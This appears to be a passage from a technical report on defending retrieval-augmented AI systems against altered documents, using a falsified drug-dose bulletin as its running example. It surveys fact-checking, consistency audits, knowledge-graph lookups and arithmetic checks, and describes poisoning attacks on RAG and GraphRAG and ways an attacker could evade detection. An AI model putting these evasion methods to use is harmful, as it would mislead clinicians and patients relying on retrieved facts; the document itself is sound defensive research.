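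If the hospital has a pinned version when an alarm is raised, a program can compare it with the new version and show that only "40" has become "60", so the person who approves changes doesn't need to review the whole bulletin. That person still has to find out from the regulator, through a channel the attacker doesn't control, whether the limit has really changed.

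## Checking decisive facts one by one

A stored hash cannot reveal a change that an attacker made before the bulletin first reached the hospital. The hospital would have to look up the dose somewhere else and compare "60 mg" directly with "40 mg". A complete check of this kind would have five steps:

1. Find the facts on which the answer depends.
2. Write each one as a record with a subject, relation, value, unit, date and scope.
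3. Look for independent statements of the same fact, starting with the original source.
4. Convert the values to a common form and compare them.
5. Accept the value, flag a conflict, or report that no second source exists.

The nurse's patient is 70 years old, so the answer depends on the dose, the age limit and the start date. One record holds all three. Suppose the system also finds a leaflet that the manufacturer printed in April 2026:

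| Field | Altered bulletin | Manufacturer's leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tarvexil | Tarvexil |
| Relation | Maximum daily dose | Maximum daily dose |
| Value | 60 | 40 |
| Unit | mg per day | mg per day |
| Date | From 1 March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Scope | Patients over 65 | Patients over 65 |

The fourth step converts the leaflet's "no more than 20 mg twice a day" to 40 mg per day. The records then cover the same patients and the same period but differ in value, so the system flags a conflict. If the leaflet had given 80 mg for adults under 65, the dose would have differed because it applied to a different patient group. A leaflet from January 2026 could not have confirmed or contradicted the bulletin's limit, which began in March.

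The conflict does not show which document is wrong. The regulator sets the limit, so the system should check the regulator's register first. It should use an address that the hospital stored earlier, since an attacker who can change the dose in a bulletin can also change its links. The agent that gathered genuine evidence for the GPE benchmark worked similarly. Wang and colleagues instructed it to fill gaps in primary sources and to avoid retellings of the same original.

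### When the regulator really has raised the limit

Counting older sources cannot separate a genuine new limit from a false one, but the dates and the register can:

| Regulator's register | Other sources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 40 mg | Conflict: the system withholds 60 mg and shows both values |
| 60 mg from 1 March 2026 | 40 mg, all dated before March | Accept: the older sources describe the previous limit |
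| Unavailable | 40 mg, all dated before March | Conflict: someone has to ask the regulator |
| Unavailable | No dose | No second source |
| 60 mg, because the attacker changed the register too | 40 mg, all dated before March | Accept, wrongly |

In the earlier example, genuine updates were three times as common as attacks, and the chance that someone had altered the bulletin was still 25% after a check against two older sources. If one attacker in 50 can also change the register, and the register gives 60 mg, that chance falls to 0.7%.

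This only works if the register is current. If the regulator publishes a bulletin in the morning and updates the register in the evening, the system will flag a genuine limit until then. The nurse would see both values and have to call the regulator.

### Comparing values across a collection

González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, automate much of this comparison. A language model reads every document in a collection and extracts facts as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Aconcagua; elevation; 6,961 m", each with a link to its source. A program groups the facts by entity and relation. If two documents give different values for the same pair, it records a conflict and lists both documents. The collection's score is

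consistency = 1 − (pairs with conflicting values / all pairs).

The test collection contained five articles, one each on physics, medicine, history, geography and biology. González and Díaz added a second version of each article with plausible false values. One changed the date of Louis XVI's execution from 21 to 28 January 1793, and another raised the highest daily dose of the statin atorvastatin from 80 to 160 mg. The program found no conflicts among 545 pairs in the genuine articles and 58 among 882 pairs when both versions were present, which gives a score of 0.93. Finding no conflicts among the genuine articles is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because articles on five different subjects share few facts.

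Extraction errors are an obvious objection to this approach. The model recovered 34 of 40 selected facts from the genuine articles, but only five of nine in history. The altered version of the article had a matching record for 24 of 27 extracted facts. If both rates held elsewhere, the system could compare about three quarters of the facts that appear in two documents.

That estimate may be too high, because a person judged the 24 matches and accepted "exact value" and "precise value" as the same relation. The program ignores only differences in capitalization and accents, so it would file those two relations separately and never compare them. It would also treat "40 mg" and "0.04 g" as a conflict, so some of the 58 conflicts could be false alarms of this kind.

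Its records also have no separate fields for date or scope, so a limit of 80 mg for younger adults could appear to contradict one of 40 mg for patients over 65. Converting units and adding the missing fields would prevent many such errors, but the model would then have to extract more details correctly.

Checking facts one by one can also miss a substitution when a relation has several correct values. Suppose an attacker replaces warfarin with ibuprofen in the bulletin's warning. The drug could be unsafe with both, so a leaflet that mentions only warfarin does not contradict the altered bulletin. To detect the missing warfarin warning, the system would have to search the other sources for facts that the bulletin lacks.

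González and Díaz also had a language model judge whether each answer agreed with all of the retrieved text. They describe four cases in which the assistant answered correctly although another passage contradicted the answer. The judge scored each answer 0.41 out of 1 and identified the competing value. Three of the four concerned the speed of light, the execution of Louis XVI and the height of Aconcagua, facts the assistant may have learned in training. The warning would matter more for an obscure dose, because the assistant could easily choose the wrong value.

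The experiment resembles an attack in which someone publishes an altered copy and the original stays in the collection. If the attacker instead edited in place the only bulletin that gives the dose, the program would find no conflict, and the consistency score could be a perfect 1.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Real document collections contain many contradictions that no attacker planted. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. In a random sample of 700 facts, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as contradictions. Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. In one case, a table dated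 the creation of a French dukedom to 1492, the year the first duke was born, although he received the title in 1515.

At that rate, a collection of 10,000 facts would contain about 330 that conflict with another fact for ordinary reasons. If an attacker altered ten more, even a perfect comparison would produce over 30 ordinary conflicts for each malicious one, so a conflict is weak evidence of tampering.

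Semnani and colleagues also tested CLAIRE on 478 facts, 41% of which contradicted something else in Wikipedia. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, CLAIRE gave the contradictory one the higher suspicion score 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 69.3%, while labeling every fact consistent would have scored 59%. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might do considerably better.

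Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from people or places with the same name, acceptable rounding, translated titles and facts about different periods. A record with a precise subject, a unit and a date could prevent several of these, but only if the document states those details. A looser tolerance for rounding would risk missing real contradictions, because 23% of the confirmed ones were numbers that differed by one unit, often years. An attacker could use the same tolerance to hide a changed year.

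Although CLAIRE makes errors, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and other tools of their choice. This suggests using the comparison to show a pharmacist two conflicting doses and letting the pharmacist choose between them.

*EXCLAIM* (2025) describes a detector for news items with pictures, in which one AI agent checks the time, place, person, event and object against retrieved evidence. That list does not include quantities, so the detector would have to be extended before it could check a dose. None of these three systems was tested on documents altered by ATA, so their results cannot show how a fact-by-fact check would compare with SecureCollaRAG, which was tested on such documents.

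### Knowledge graphs as a second source

A system can also look up a fact in a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Paris; capital of; France". Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, tried this on news articles after replacing the names of people, organisations or places. For example, they replaced the investor Relay Ventures with Samsung in a report that the start-up PubNub had raised $23 million.

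Their detector looked every name up in YAGO 4, a graph of general knowledge. It then combined the facts it found with an analysis of the text by RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Half of the 8,000 test articles were genuine, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The ranges in the table cover three methods of choosing the replacement names.

| Names replaced, at most | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and graph | Replaced names identified |
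|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.6–67.1% | 65.8–68.3% | 0–9.1% |
| Two | 74.1–78.4% | 74.8–79.0% | 1.6–4.6% |
| Three | 78.8–84.3% | 79.1–84.4% | 12.1–14.0% |

The graph never raised accuracy by as much as two percentage points, and it sometimes lowered it. Most of the detector's success probably came from names that did not fit the surrounding text, which would explain why three replacements were easier to detect than one. YAGO contained only about a tenth of the names in an average article, and a general graph is unlikely to list the investors in one round of funding. The detector also used a classifier trained on background information about all the names, and did not search for a stored fact that contradicted the article.

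A graph limited to one field can cover it more fully. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph to check language models' answers. They studied corrupted training data, not altered documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard tests did not change. The graph check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, it screened answers in nearly real time.

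Checking the answer instead of the stored document could also catch a dose that an attacker changed on its way to the model. But a graph of medical relationships is better suited to detecting a reversed relationship, such as "can cause fainting" changed to "can prevent fainting", than a changed dose. To check a dose, the graph would also need the number, unit, age group and date.

The precision would probably be much lower in everyday use. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, a precision of 81.3% means that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. If 1% of an assistant's answers were harmful, only about 4% of the check's alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The check could still be useful as a prompt to consult a second source, but a hospital could not block every answer the check flagged. For clinical use, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical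 Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends testing models' outputs against biomedical knowledge bases and checking where retrieved content came from.

### Arithmetic inside one document

Some false values contradict other numbers in the same document, so a program can detect them without a second source. Take an invented summary of a trial:

> For four weeks from Monday 3 March 2025, 28 patients each took 40 mg of Tarvexil a day, a total of 1,120 mg per patient. Seven patients (25%) felt dizzy. The mean score was 3.57 on a sleep scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7.

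Almost every number here depends on another:

| Change | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg becomes 60 mg | 60 mg × 28 days | 1,680 mg instead of 1,120 mg |
| Seven patients become two | 2 / 28 | 7% instead of 25% |
| March becomes April | Calendar | 3 April 2025 was a Thursday |
| 3.57 becomes 3.59 | Whole-number total | No possible total gives this mean |

The last check is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The sum of 28 whole-number scores must itself be a whole number. A sum of 100 gives a mean of 3.57, and a sum of 101 gives 3.61. A mean of 3.59 would need a sum of about 100.5, which is impossible.

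The mean of 28 scores can end in only 28 of the 100 pairs of decimals. If an attacker replaced ".57" with another pair at random, the test would catch the change about 73% of the time. It catches fewer changes as the number of scores grows, and with 100 or more scores it catches none, because every mean with two decimals is possible. The test can also raise false alarms, for example if one patient skipped the question or if each score was an average of several answers.

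The published account of Alber and colleagues' results contains an inconsistency of this type. The F1 score normally follows from precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 81.3% and a recall of 91.9% give an F1 of 86.3%, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports 85.7%. Rounding cannot explain the gap. A precision of 80.3% would give the reported F1, so someone may have mistyped a digit, or the researchers may have averaged F1 over several runs. Finding the actual cause requires checking the original study.

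Programs suit such checks because they are exact and take little compute. The agent that collected evidence for GPE had tools for arithmetic and for finding the current date. Wang and colleagues did not require the verifiers they tested to use these tools, so GPE's results don't show how much the tools would help against altered documents.

An attacker can defeat arithmetic checks by changing all the linked values together, as the person who altered David Satter's report did with its totals and dates. If an attacker has a 10% chance of overlooking each linked value, the chance of overlooking at least one of ten is 65%. A careful attacker with a language model and a calculator might overlook far fewer.

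### Copies and facts with only one source

Outside sources are harder for the attacker to change, but several of them may have copied the same document. A drug database that imports the regulator's bulletins every night would contain the false 60 mg by the next morning.

The best reply to this objection is to trace each statement to its origin and count each origin once. GPE's knowledge graph provides some of the necessary information by merging documents with the same web address and linking each document to its publisher, which exposes repeated use of one source. It would not by itself reveal that two publishers had copied the same press release. Dates can help if the database keeps earlier versions, because the change from 40 to 60 mg will appear just after an import. The system should then treat the database as a copy of the bulletin and consult the register.

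Some facts have no independent source to check them against. For example, a company may publish its quarterly revenue in only one report, and a hospital may have only one document about a local procedure.

Of the systems in earlier trials, RobustRAG would pass on a dose found in only one document if no other document contradicted it, whereas Cordon-MAS would probably reject the dose even if it were correct. A system that can return "no second source", as well as accept or reject a fact, can show the nurse the dose with that warning. The hospital could require staff to call the regulator before acting on an unconfirmed dose, but let them use an unconfirmed telephone extension without further checks.

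An attacker can still choose facts that appear only once. The warning would also lose its effect if it accompanied most answers. A hospital could need fewer warnings by arranging a second source for its most important facts in advance, such as a direct feed from the regulator's register.

### Graphs built from altered text

A knowledge graph is a poor second source if its facts come from the documents it is supposed to check. This matters for GraphRAG, a form of RAG that builds a graph from the document collection. A language model extracts entities and relations from each passage, and the system merges them and summarizes groups of closely connected entities. The model then answers questions partly from these summaries.

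Merging gives some protection against ordinary poisoning. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG's fabricated passages on four sets of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several connected facts, the attack succeeded on 88.4% of questions with ordinary RAG and 57.6% with GraphRAG. On medical questions, the rates were 69.5% and 58.9%. Liang and colleagues explain that the model often leaves false details out of the graph when it reads them alongside genuine text. The search also favours well-connected entities, and an isolated false statement has few connections.

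But a false relation in the graph can affect every question that depends on it. Liang and colleagues' own attack added passages that replaced one relation with another, for example by naming a different technique for the Stuxnet malware, and added further text to support the change. That single change could mislead the system about how to detect Stuxnet and how to stop it. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases. Because it fabricates passages, it does not show what an altered document alone would do.

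In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in-place edits. Their targeted attack rewrote a few passages closely connected to a question's subject before GraphRAG built its graph from the text. Across *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles on financial crises, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.3% of the targeted questions, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. In *The Little Prince*, it changed an average of 155 of 94,496 words, and in one case only 48. Some edits changed a passage's tone instead of a fact, so they fall outside this report's definition of an altered document.

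A second attack left the facts in place but made it unclear whom or what they were about, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vaguer phrase. The system then failed to recognise that two passages were about the same person or thing. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in a text about the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

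The second attack can hide a correct source from a fact-by-fact check. Suppose an attacker raises the dose in the bulletin and changes "Tarvexil" to "this medicine" in a leaflet that gives the true limit. If the extractor no longer links the leaflet to Tarvexil, the system will report that no second source exists, although the correct dose is still in the collection.

Wen and colleagues also tested three detectors. One measured perplexity, one asked a language model to find contaminated passages, and one compared the meaning of the original and changed text. None had an F1 above 0.13. The researchers did not test checking individual facts against an independent source, which could detect the targeted attack if the false value contradicted a record that the attacker had not changed.

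It would help to keep every value linked to its document, as González and Díaz do, instead of merging conflicting statements into one summary. A system could also compare the facts extracted from a new version of a document with those from the previous version. If an edit changed "Tarvexil" to "this medicine", a record would disappear, and someone could investigate why. This comparison would produce false alarms, because a language model may extract slightly different facts each time it reads the same text.

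The surest defence is to build the graph from sources outside the collection, though its quality still depends on how new facts are added. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a malicious paper written by a language model could corrupt biomedical graphs built from published research. A graph that takes its dose limits directly from the regulator would avoid this kind of attack, but it would still repeat any error in the regulator's data.

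### The cost of checking

Checking every fact in a large collection would take a lot of computation. The five genuine articles in González and Díaz's test contained about 12,700 words and produced 545 pairs, or 109 per article. At that rate, 10,000 articles would produce about 1.1 million pairs. A program can quickly compare pairs that are already in an index, but a language model has to read all the documents first. Searching for outside evidence takes much more computation. CLAIRE can take up to ten steps for each fact and retrieves 15 passages per search, so a full check of the 10,000 articles could involve more than 160 million passages.

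The nurse's question depends on a single record. Checking it by the same method would require at most 150 passages, and perhaps only one lookup in the regulator's register. SAFE checks every part of a claim, including parts that nobody disputes or needs, whereas a fact-by-fact check could cover only the decisive ones.

A hospital could do much of this work before anyone asks a question. It could check each dose when a bulletin first arrives and store the result with the bulletin's hash. It would need to repeat the check only when the bulletin's text or the regulator's entry changed.
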